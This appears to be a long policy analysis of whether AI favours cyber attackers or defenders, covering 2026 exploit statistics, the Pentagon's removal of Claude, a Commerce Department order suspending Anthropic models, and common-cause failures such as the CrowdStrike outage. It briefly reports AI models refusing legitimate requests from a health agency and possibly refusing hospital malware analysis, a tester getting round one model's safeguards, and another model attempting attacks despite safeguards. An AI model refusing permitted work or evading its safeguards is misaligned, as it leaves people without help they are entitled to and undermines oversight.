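Until September 2026, AI seemed to have done little to increase attacks. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. The security company Rapid7 reached a similar conclusion about the third quarter. In Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026), one of its vice presidents says that an explosion in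 attacks "hasn't materialized", and that only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI as part of an operation.

Later figures are less reassuring. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google counted 141 flaws that attackers used between January and August 2026, against 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose by two thirds, from about 10.6 to 17.6. The monthly average of newly published flaws rose by about 80%, if one compares the 57,883 that the website Zero Day Clock counted in those eight months with the 48,150 that KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives for all of 2025. On Google's count, attackers' use of flaws grew nearly as fast as the discovery of new ones.

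Other lists also show an increase, though the size varies. According to NDTV, CISA confirmed attacks on 283 flaws in roughly the first ten months of 2026, up from 245 in all of 2025, an increase of about 40% per month. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that, according to VulnCheck in November, attackers were still using about 1.4% of published flaws. Since the number of published flaws had more than doubled in a year, this means attackers were using about twice as many.

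VulnCheck's own totals suggest that the increase came mostly in the second half of the year. It had identified 495 exploited flaws by the end of June and had added a total of 1,363 to its list by mid-November. If both figures use the same method, the rate rose from about 80 a month to about 190. Some of that rise may reflect better detection, because such lists record when somebody noticed an attack rather than when it began.

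A count of exploited flaws is also a poor measure of how many people are harmed. Attackers might use one flaw against a single embassy and another against 10,000 shops. The Russian security company Kaspersky counts how many of its users encounter programs that exploit flaws, which is closer to a measure of attacks. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, that number rose 21% among Windows users and 37% among Linux users, according to CNews' *Число критических уязвимостей в III квартале 2026 г. выросло в 2,5 раза* (2026). One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and Kaspersky sells tools for managing flaws.

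Google doubts that most of the increase came from newly discovered zero-days. It thinks attackers may be using AI to study patches and public descriptions of flaws and quickly turn n-days into attacks. Zero-days averaged 8 a month in 2025 and 11 in 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that 22 came in August alone. With numbers this small, one busy month changes the average a good deal.

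If Google is right, defenders who install patches quickly can still avoid most of the new attacks, but they have less time to do it. Rapid7 found an average of three days between the disclosure of a severe flaw and its first use in an attack. For all exploited flaws, VulnCheck's median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. A company that takes two weeks to update its workstations will be too late for many of the severe flaws.

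Defenders can make up some of the lost time by choosing what to fix first. Google saw attacks on only one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026, so most of the backlog may never be attacked. In June CISA dropped its fixed deadlines and told organisations to begin with flaws attackers already use and machines exposed to the internet. This works only if defenders can recognise the dangerous flaws in time. Google describes one case in which an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and attackers were using it within four days of its disclosure.

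### Why the same tools help some defenders and not others

Slayton argues that the offence-defence balance depends on organisational costs, mainly those of hiring skilled people and managing them well. In her 2017 article *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, she estimated that Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, very probably cost the attackers much more than the defence cost Iran.

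Slayton's argument fits the results of 2026 well. AI makes skill easier to obtain for both sides. It does much less to reduce the work of management, such as getting permission to stop a machine or persuading a supplier to release a patch, and defenders have more of that work to do. AI should therefore help most where a defender lacks only skill. Mozilla has authority over its own code and can send updates to its users, so it needed a better way to find flaws. A hospital with old scanners, however, may already know about more flaws than it can fix.

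Organisations have also held back the use of tools from DARPA's contest. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the third-placed team, Theori, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators didn't understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and others wanted the tools but couldn't get permission to use them.

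In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) share the NCSC's worry about what they call trailing-edge organisations, which have old systems and too few security staff. Many have survived with weak security because attackers had little to gain from them, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to change that.

An attack is worth making when $pV > c$, where $p$ is its chance of success, $V$ is what the attacker would gain and $c$ is what the attempt costs. If an attempt costs £5,000 and succeeds one time in twenty, the attacker must stand to gain more than £100,000. If AI reduces the cost to £65, the price of one attempt in the British test, that threshold falls to £1,300 at the same success rate. The real fall will be smaller, because criminals still have to negotiate ransoms and launder the money. But AI agents may still make it worth attacking small targets, such as dental practices,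 that didn't justify an expert's time.

Saboteurs shut down refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets, and France blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Clubic reports that investigators found the compromised equipment included a type of controller that had received no patches from its maker since March. When VulnCheck published 14 flaws in a controller of the same family, its decoy machines recorded the first attempt to exploit one of them 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in a public database. However good their AI was, the supermarkets had no patch to install and could only replace the controllers or disconnect them from the internet.

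Tuncdogan thinks the danger is greatest before defenders have adopted the tools that attackers use. Hacking programs such as Metasploit caused similar alarm in the 2000s and then became standard tools for security testers. Anthropic also expects a risky interim period, but it expects software to be much safer afterwards because developers will catch flaws before release.

AI could plausibly help defenders more than attackers at companies like Mozilla, but only if they repair flaws faster than they create new ones. AI also writes a growing share of new code, often for people who can't judge its quality. The transition to a defenders' advantage may not end for organisations that keep the same equipment for fifteen years, because an attacker in 2035 could still find a controller that its maker stopped patching in 2026.

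### Biological and physical defence

In biology, too, the slowest step limits how much AI can help. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but Americans could not get the vaccine until December. An AI that designed vaccines in an hour would have saved a few days out of eleven months. AI could help much more if it shortened trials or production, or warned of an outbreak weeks earlier.

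Other lessons from software do not carry over to biology. A developer can copy a patch to a billion phones at almost no cost, and the patch closes that flaw for good, but every person needs a separate dose of a vaccine, and the virus can evolve to escape it. Biological attackers face physical limits too, because they need materials, equipment and practical skill, and a failed experiment could infect them. The evidence from cyber security therefore can't show which side AI favours in biology.

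Low average rates of attack are also less comforting there, because a single engineered pandemic could kill millions.

In missile and drone defence, as in software, better detection brings little benefit if the defender lacks the means to act on it. Here the limit is the supply of interceptors. Suppose an army has 100 interceptors, each of which can be fired once and hits its target 80% of the time, so it can expect to stop 80 drones. If AI raises the hit rate to 95%, the army can expect to stop 95, but the enemy can cancel the gain by sending 15 more drones. AI gives the defender a lasting benefit only if the defender can also replace its interceptors as cheaply and quickly as the enemy can build drones.

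### What would settle the question

Counts of flaws will not settle whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, because they reflect the number of researchers looking as well as the danger. Zero Day Clock notes that more organisations may now assign official identifiers to flaws, which raises the count of published flaws without making anyone less safe. It therefore does not divide the number of flaws exploited by the number published.

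Comparing organisations that use AI with those that don't is not enough either. In IBM's 2024 study of data breaches, organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security lost over $2 million less per breach on average, as Woodward and Rogoyski note. But a firm that can afford such tools can probably also afford good engineers and backups, which would reduce its losses anyway.

A randomised trial would separate these effects. A government could offer an AI defence service to a few thousand hospitals, schools and small firms chosen by lottery, and compare their losses with those of similar organisations that were not chosen. If 5% of the organisations would normally suffer a serious break-in each year and the service halved that rate, a trial with about 900 in each group would probably detect the difference. If the service only cut the rate to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700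 in each group.

Attackers might move from the protected organisations to their neighbours, which would make the service look more useful than it was. To check for this, the trial could offer the service to every hospital in some regions and none in others, then compare the regions' total losses. It should also record how long each patch takes to reach the machines, so that researchers can tell whether AI sped up the slowest step.

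The trial would measure how much AI helps defenders. To find out how much it helps attackers, researchers would have to track losses among the organisations without the service for several years and investigate how much of the work in each attack AI did. If those losses rose while losses in the protected group stayed level, AI would be helping both sides, but only the defenders who had it would be keeping up with attackers.

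## What happens when access to the AI is withdrawn

An AI system protects people only while they can use it. In 2026, two decisions by the US government took AI away from defenders who were using it. The Pentagon gave up the only frontier model on its classified networks and needed about seven months to replace it. Then an order from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide within hours.

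### The Pentagon gives up Claude

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had its own version, Claude Gov, and in July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. The terms allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and help with offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

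In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

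Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, the two uses Anthropic prohibited (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The Pentagon objected instead to a supplier having a say in the matter. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, that an army can't plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful uses of it.

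On 24 February Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out.

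Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, citing an urgent national security interest. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records Anthropic's complaint in court that it had to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while other contractors could not use it. The armed forces used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

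The 180 days ran out around the start of September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that about 90% of the work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the work on Maven, a military data system run by Palantir, had moved months earlier. The Pentagon now uses models from several companies instead of one.

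Michael told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude, and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He was defending his own department's decision, and he cited users' opinions rather than tests. But he admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever happened with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors.

The Pentagon relied heavily on Claude, but the episode doesn't show that it depended on AI in the strict sense. Showing that would require knowing how well its analysts could work without any AI, which they never had to do. Claude was what Shelby calls "substitutable", though replacing it took seven months. The Pentagon also chose the timetable and could keep using Claude until the new models were ready. If it had lost access to Claude overnight during the war, a replacement seven months later would have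 been little help.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic, finding that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it. The law in her case also required a risk that an adversary would sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no such risk. The government had conceded that Anthropic could not access Claude once it was running on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic also could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so its restrictions were promises in a contract.

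On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law applies to what a supplier does, regardless of why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

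The majority has a point about the practical risk. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Lin saw no sign of malice, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a refusal in the first week of an outbreak would delay epidemiologists whatever the developer intended. That risk is a good reason to test a model before relying on it and to have a second one available, but a much weaker reason to bar other companies from using it in Pentagon work.

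The ruling could also affect other suppliers, since developers commonly train models to refuse some requests. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want military AI trained to refuse to take part in a coup. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon might treat that training as a supply chain risk unless it had agreed to it.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work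 contractors do for it, but this ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a client note from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, points out that the government needed to win only one of the two cases to cause trouble for contractors. A company that built Claude into a product for the Pentagon now risks breaching its contract by keeping the model or disrupting its service by removing it.

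Even so, the government did not want to lose Anthropic's newest defensive tool, Mythos. In May Michael called it "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch flaws, and in August Lin noted that officials were still discussing how to work with Anthropic on it.

### The letter of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

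The department did not publish its legal reasoning. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks it probably relied on the export regulations that also cover advanced chips. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement at once, without public consultation, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

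Whether export rules reach that far depends on what Anthropic was exporting. A model's parameters are the clearest case because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks Claude a question. A control on parameters alone would not have affected foreign customers, but would have locked out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The government could also argue that certain answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology, but to ban all foreign use it would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't block such answers. Export law has not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software that runs on American servers, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend it. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Pentagon case, still calls the legal basis plausible.

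The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way round Fable's safeguards that could be used to make a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and acted only when the company refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow loophole that revealed a handful of minor software flaws. It said the government had known about these flaws before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too.

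Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the test. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, which makes more sense if the problem was a specific fault in Fable's safeguards than if it was the abilities themselves. Hegseth did not help the government's case when he celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic from the Pentagon.

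Allied governments were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, write that government and business users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no claim under their contracts. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate and former interior minister, said a nation that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration who had backed Anthropic in court, was baffled that Washington would loosen controls on chips for China while cutting off its allies. Yann LeCun blamed Amodei, whose warnings about AI he considers fearmongering.

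The order was also hard to reconcile with American policy. One week earlier, a presidential memorandum had told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend, or modify it without the government's approval. As Just Security observes, the government then made Anthropic treat allies in a way that it would not let suppliers treat the United States.

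Access returned in stages. Before the end of June, the Commerce Department authorised Anthropic to release the models to specific trusted partners, according to a law firm's note that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Other users had to wait longer. This order favours large, well-connected organisations, which are also the most likely to have another tool.

The immediate harm was probably small. Most of these defenders were using Mythos to find flaws, and software maintainers already had far more reports than they could handle, so a short break in the search would hardly have changed how many flaws got fixed. An interruption would matter much more to a hospital that used the model to contain intrusions.

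### Five ways to lose an AI system

In the break-even model, losing access counts as an AI failure even if the system itself works perfectly. Access can be lost in at least five ways, which call for different precautions.

| What ends access | Example | Likely warning | What might replace the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's rules | Claude refuses requests from a health agency | None | A model with different limits |
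| The supplier's government | The letter of 12 June | Hours | A model from another country, or one the defender runs itself |
| The customer's own politics | The Pentagon removes Claude | Months, if leaders allow a phase-out | Any model the leaders will accept |
| Commercial failure | A supplier goes bankrupt or drops a product | Weeks or months | A competitor's model |
| Technical outage | A data centre loses power | None | A model running somewhere else |

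The Pentagon's dispute began over the supplier's rules, but it was the Pentagon that ended the arrangement. No contract with a supplier protects against a decision by the customer's own leadership. Even a ministry that owned its model and the computers it runs on could lose the use of both if a new minister distrusted the people who built the model.

The likelihood that an AI supplier will fail commercially is hard to judge. Woodward and Rogoyski write that most frontier developers carry more debt relative to their income than almost any other industry would tolerate. Investors valued Anthropic at almost $2 trillion when it listed its shares in November 2026, so they evidently do not expect it to collapse soon. But a healthy company can still raise its prices or retire a model that a customer has spent a year adapting to. Tuncdogan adds in his RUSI commentary that a merger or a change of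 owner could make a supplier unsuitable for sensitive work.

### Being ready to switch

How much a defender loses depends on how much warning it gets and how quickly it can replace the model. Let $N$ be the days of notice, $T$ the days needed to bring a replacement into service, and $E$ the extra loss expected on each day without AI. The total is

$$E \times \max(0,\ T-N).$$

Suppose an electricity company expects to lose an extra £20,000 for each day without its AI model and needs 60 days to replace it. If access ends without notice, the company loses £1.2 million. Thirty days' notice would halve that. A second model that engineers have already tested and can start in two days would cut the full loss to £40,000, even without notice. Preparing a backup therefore saves more than a promise of notice, and doesn't depend on anyone keeping that promise.

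Preparation has to include security vetting, which took Anthropic 18 months for top secret work. An army that began vetting a new supplier after losing its only one might wait just as long, three times the Pentagon's 180 days. Staff also have to check that the second model raises alarms at the right level, and repeat the check whenever either model changes.

Tuncdogan proposes that Britain build a cyber defence platform that it controls and that can run different models. The platform would send less sensitive work to the best commercial model, and classified material or secret code to an open or British model on local computers. It would keep its own records and could divide work among suppliers so that none of them saw all of it. If one supplier became unreliable, the operators could move its work to another.

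He would also have organisations run British and commercial tools on the same tasks, and share cleaned-up results with public bodies such as the NCSC. The comparison would show which kinds of flaw the British tools miss, and so where public money would help most. It would also test the fallback regularly. But the platform would become a tempting target, and a fault in it could cut off every model at once. Defenders would need a simple way to reach at least one model without the platform.

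Using several suppliers reduces the risk of losing access, but less so if they are all in one country, where a single government order can cut off all of them. Suppose each American supplier has a 2% chance per year of failing a customer for reasons of its own, and there is a 1% chance per year of a government order that cuts off all of them. A customer with one supplier has about a 3% chance of losing access. With two American suppliers, the chance of losing both is just over 1%, and adding a third hardly reduces the risk, because nearly all of what remains comes from the government. If the second supplier is instead in another country with the same risks, and the two countries act independently, the chance of losing both falls to about 0.09%.

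Losing access matters less to the Pentagon, which has little reason to fear that the US government will cut it off from every American model. For France or Britain it is the main problem, and they have few supplier countries to choose from. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier models.

### Guarantees and open models

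Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a layered strategy that includes guaranteed access negotiated with the producing states. A guarantee from a company would offer little protection, because the company has to obey its government whatever it has promised its customers. A promise between governments would be more reliable, although the June order took no account of alliances. Allies would probably do better to ask for something narrower than permanent access. For example, Washington could put their cyber agencies on a list of trusted users in advance, rather than approving partners after everyone has lost access to the model.

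Access to an open-weight model is more certain, because nobody can remotely switch off a copy that a defender runs on its own computers. Defenders got a better option in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The joint British and American assessment of its ability to carry out attacks also gives some idea of how good a fallback it would be. In the simulated company network, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. On a benchmark of attacks on Chrome's V8 engine, it scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open model's 24% but well behind the closed models.

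These tests measured attacking ability, so they are only a rough guide to how well Kimi K3 would defend a network. They suggest that a defender who had to fall back on it would miss some flaws that a closed model would find, but would still have a capable tool. That might be good enough for a few weeks, but over a longer period the downloaded copy would fall further behind closed models unless Moonshot or someone else kept publishing better models.

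Kimi K3 is expensive to run. Its 2.8 trillion parameters, even compressed to half a byte each, would fill 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, which requires an AI server costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. A small hospital could not justify buying one for an emergency that may never come, but a national health service could keep a few for all its hospitals. It would have to decide which hospitals to serve first if they all needed help at once.

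Woodward and Rogoyski find this option more capable than people assume, but also more politically exposed. A Western government might itself remove this fallback by forbidding its agencies to use a Chinese model. The model also needs close supervision. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the tests, and Moonshot warns that it may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous.

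### What Galileo can teach

European governments have faced a similar problem with satellite navigation. The American military built GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. European governments did not want their transport and emergency services to depend on a system that the United States could degrade or cut off. In 2002 they agreed to fund their own, Galileo, which began its first services in December 2016 and cost roughly €10 billion.

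Galileo shows that a group of countries can end this kind of dependence if they are willing to wait and pay. It also shows the benefit of equipment that works with more than one system. When Galileo's services failed for about a week in July 2019, most users hardly noticed because their receivers also picked up GPS. A defence platform that could switch models would give its users similar protection.

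Sharing an AI model with other countries carries political risks of its own. Britain helped fund and build Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, then lost access to its encrypted service for governments when it left the EU. It considered building its own satellites but dropped the plan in 2020. Countries that share an AI model should therefore agree in advance on what happens to a member that leaves. Unlike a satellite, a model can be copied, so they could let that member keep a copy of the parameters.

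The comparison with Galileo does not hold over time. A navigation satellite remains useful for a decade or more and does not need to outsmart an opponent. But the cost of building the most advanced AI models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. At that rate, a project that took as long as Galileo would produce a model many generations out of date.

The same growth makes it much cheaper to match older models than to build the leading ones. A group of countries that aimed to match the best models from two years earlier would pay between a quarter and a twelfth of what the leaders were spending. Their model could probably still sort alarms and check code for familiar mistakes. It would be a poor defence against new kinds of attack designed with the latest models, so the group would still need access to an American or Chinese model to defend against them.

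Woodward and Rogoyski therefore think small and middle powers should give up on training frontier models at the leaders' pace. These countries can still control where models run, what data the models see and who may use them, which also requires keeping enough skilled people at home. Tuncdogan similarly argues that Britain can't compete across the whole industry, so it should use its limited computing power for the work where dependence would be most dangerous.

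### Why a producing state keeps the switch

The United States has good reasons to keep some power to cut off access. A model that can find flaws for an allied bank can also find them for the bank's attackers, and its developer may discover only after release that the safeguards don't work. An unconditional guarantee to allies would stop the government from withdrawing the model even if its safeguards failed, and allies would be among the victims of any resulting attacks. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei himself had argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. He wanted outside experts to assess those risks, and he wanted protection against political favouritism.

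Whether a cut-off makes people safer depends on what else attackers can use. Let $A$ be the daily damage that attackers would do with the model, $s$ the share of it that switching the model off would prevent, and $D$ the daily loss to defenders who can no longer use it. The cut-off helps when

$$sA > D.$$

If attackers would do £10 million of damage a day and defenders would lose £2 million, the order is justified only if the share of damage it prevents, $s$, is more than 20%. If Anthropic is right that other public models could do the same things, attackers would have switched to those models and $s$ would have been close to zero. But $s$ could have been high enough to justify the order if Sacks is right that Fable had become an unusually dangerous tool.

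Each time Washington cuts off access to American AI without clear rules, allies have more reason to build their own models or download Chinese ones, and the power to withdraw access becomes less useful. Rozenshtein reports that the government wanted a quick settlement partly because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. He thinks Congress should set standards and a procedure for orders that withdraw access.

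The United States has already accepted narrower control over satellite navigation. In 2001 it objected to Europe's Galileo system, partly because the planned signals overlapped with its own military signals, so it could not have jammed an enemy's use of Galileo without disrupting its own forces. In 2004 the Europeans agreed to change the signals. By then the United States had stopped degrading civilian GPS worldwide, and in 2007 it decided to buy new satellites without that ability, but it kept the means to deny navigation to an enemy in a particular region.

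The equivalent for AI would be to suspend one dangerous function, or cut off particular users, while hospitals and allied cyber agencies kept access to the rest. In June, Anthropic could not cut off users by nationality because it did not know enough about them. Suppliers could collect proof of identity from customers who want the strongest cyber tools, though this would somewhat reduce privacy and convenience. A small charity might find the checks too much trouble, but a national cyber agency would pass them with little difficulty.

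## Whether separate defences would fail together

A second AI model is a good fallback only if whatever stopped the first model doesn't stop it too. The same is true of defences that work at the same time. Like Barten and Martin, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends a Swiss cheese approach of several independent, overlapping layers of defence. Making sure that the layers are independent is the hard part.

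### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose an attack has to get past three AI defences, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. Now suppose that a fifth of each defence's misses have a cause that all three share, such as a type of attack that was absent from their training data. Then 2% of attacks get past all three for that reason. If the other misses, 8% for each defence, are independent, they add about 0.05%. The total is about 2%, about twenty times as many as if all the misses were independent.

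This is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The beta factor, $\beta$, is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. If each of $n$ layers fails with probability $q$, the chance that all of them fail is approximately

$$\beta q + \big((1-\beta)q\big)^n.$$

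Adding similar layers reduces only the second term, so the total can never fall below $\beta q$. The table shows this for layers that each miss 10% of attacks.

| Misses that have a shared cause ($\beta$) | Attacks that pass three layers | Attacks that pass six layers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| All | 10% | 10% |

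*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to techniques for keeping AI systems safe. It concludes that researchers should often choose a technique that fails in different cases from the others, even if it fails more often. For instance, if one layer of defence misses 10% of attacks, adding a second that also misses 10%, including half of those the first misses, would cut the attacks that get through to about 5%. Adding a layer that misses 30% of attacks, but independently of the first, would cut them to 3%.

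For well-designed industrial equipment, $\beta$ is usually between 1% and 10%, according to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), which uses 20% to represent poorly separated equipment. Engineers often estimate $\beta$ with a 37-question checklist from the safety standard IEC 61508, although Rausand and Lundteigen note complaints that its scores seem arbitrary. There is no established range of $\beta$ for AI defences.

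The model overstates the risk of all three layers failing together by assuming that a shared cause defeats every layer, when it might defeat only two. But it also treats failures as random, which understates the risk because attackers choose their methods. An attacker who discovers which 2% of attacks get past all three layers will use only those.

### What AI defences have in common

Rival security products may share a data centre as well as an AI model, so one power failure or government order could stop them all. Customers can find such links fairly easily if suppliers disclose what their products run on.

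Shared blind spots are harder to find. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, worries about companies that use one family of models to write, defend and test software. He lists what these models may share, including training data, training methods and ancestry. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public code, including its mistakes. Ghanem cites an analysis of 331,000 programs written by nine models, which found flaws in at least 62% of the programs and broadly the same errors from every model. If one model has learned to treat an insecure pattern as normal, another that learned from the same code may not flag it. Anyone who corrupted a popular public dataset could also affect many models at once.

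Models trained with similar methods can behave in similar ways. If two companies train their models to refuse anything that looks like hacking, both models may refuse to help a hospital analyse the malware on its network, in which case switching from one to the other would not help.

Developers also build models from other models, by retraining an open-weight model or distilling a stronger one. If a defender's fallback model was distilled from its main model, the two may therefore share blind spots.

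Defences bought from separate organisations can still fail together. Ghanem points to IEEE 1012, a standard for independent checks on software, which requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies could meet all three requirements and still license the same model.

### The CrowdStrike update

Defences from one supplier also share an update channel. Security software needs frequent updates because attackers keep changing their methods, and a faulty update can reach every customer within minutes.

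At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike released an update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of an attack. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the update contained detection rules with 21 fields, but Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because the 21st field had always contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, so Falcon never needed the missing value. The new rules required a specific value in that field, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list in memory and crashed Windows.

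Falcon could crash computers because part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can monitor activity across the whole computer. It also loads early during startup, so many machines crashed again when restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff often had to repair the crashed computers by hand, one at a time.

The Hacker News (2024) reported that the CrowdStrike update disabled millions of Windows devices. Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but they included machines that airlines, banks and hospitals needed. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) records that more than 97% of Windows computers with Falcon were back online by 24 July and about 99% by 29 July.

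The CrowdStrike failure is the clearest case of a protective product causing an outage. AI did not cause it, and CrowdStrike says the faulty rules were separate from the AI detection in the same product. But an AI defence with the same access and update channel could fail in the same way. A spare server would not have helped a hospital if both servers ran Falcon and received the faulty file.

CrowdStrike has since begun to release such updates in stages and lets customers choose when to install them. If it had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines first, it might have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. But the other 99% have to wait for protection, which matters if an attack is already spreading. Staged release also works best for faults that people notice quickly. If an update made an AI model miss one kind of attack, no computer would crash, and the fault could pass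 through every stage.

### Failures that spread

The crashes were a common-cause failure, which became a cascade when an airline had to cancel flights because its crews were in the wrong cities. Sharma and Pursiainen find that infrastructure failures most often escalate in electricity and information technology, because so many other services need them. They argue that an AI failure could also spread far beyond its starting point in this way, but they give no measurements.

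The North American blackout of August 2003 involved both kinds of failure. Alarm software at an Ohio electricity company stalled, and the backup server failed too after taking over the same stalled software, so the operators didn't realise how many power lines they were losing. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people.

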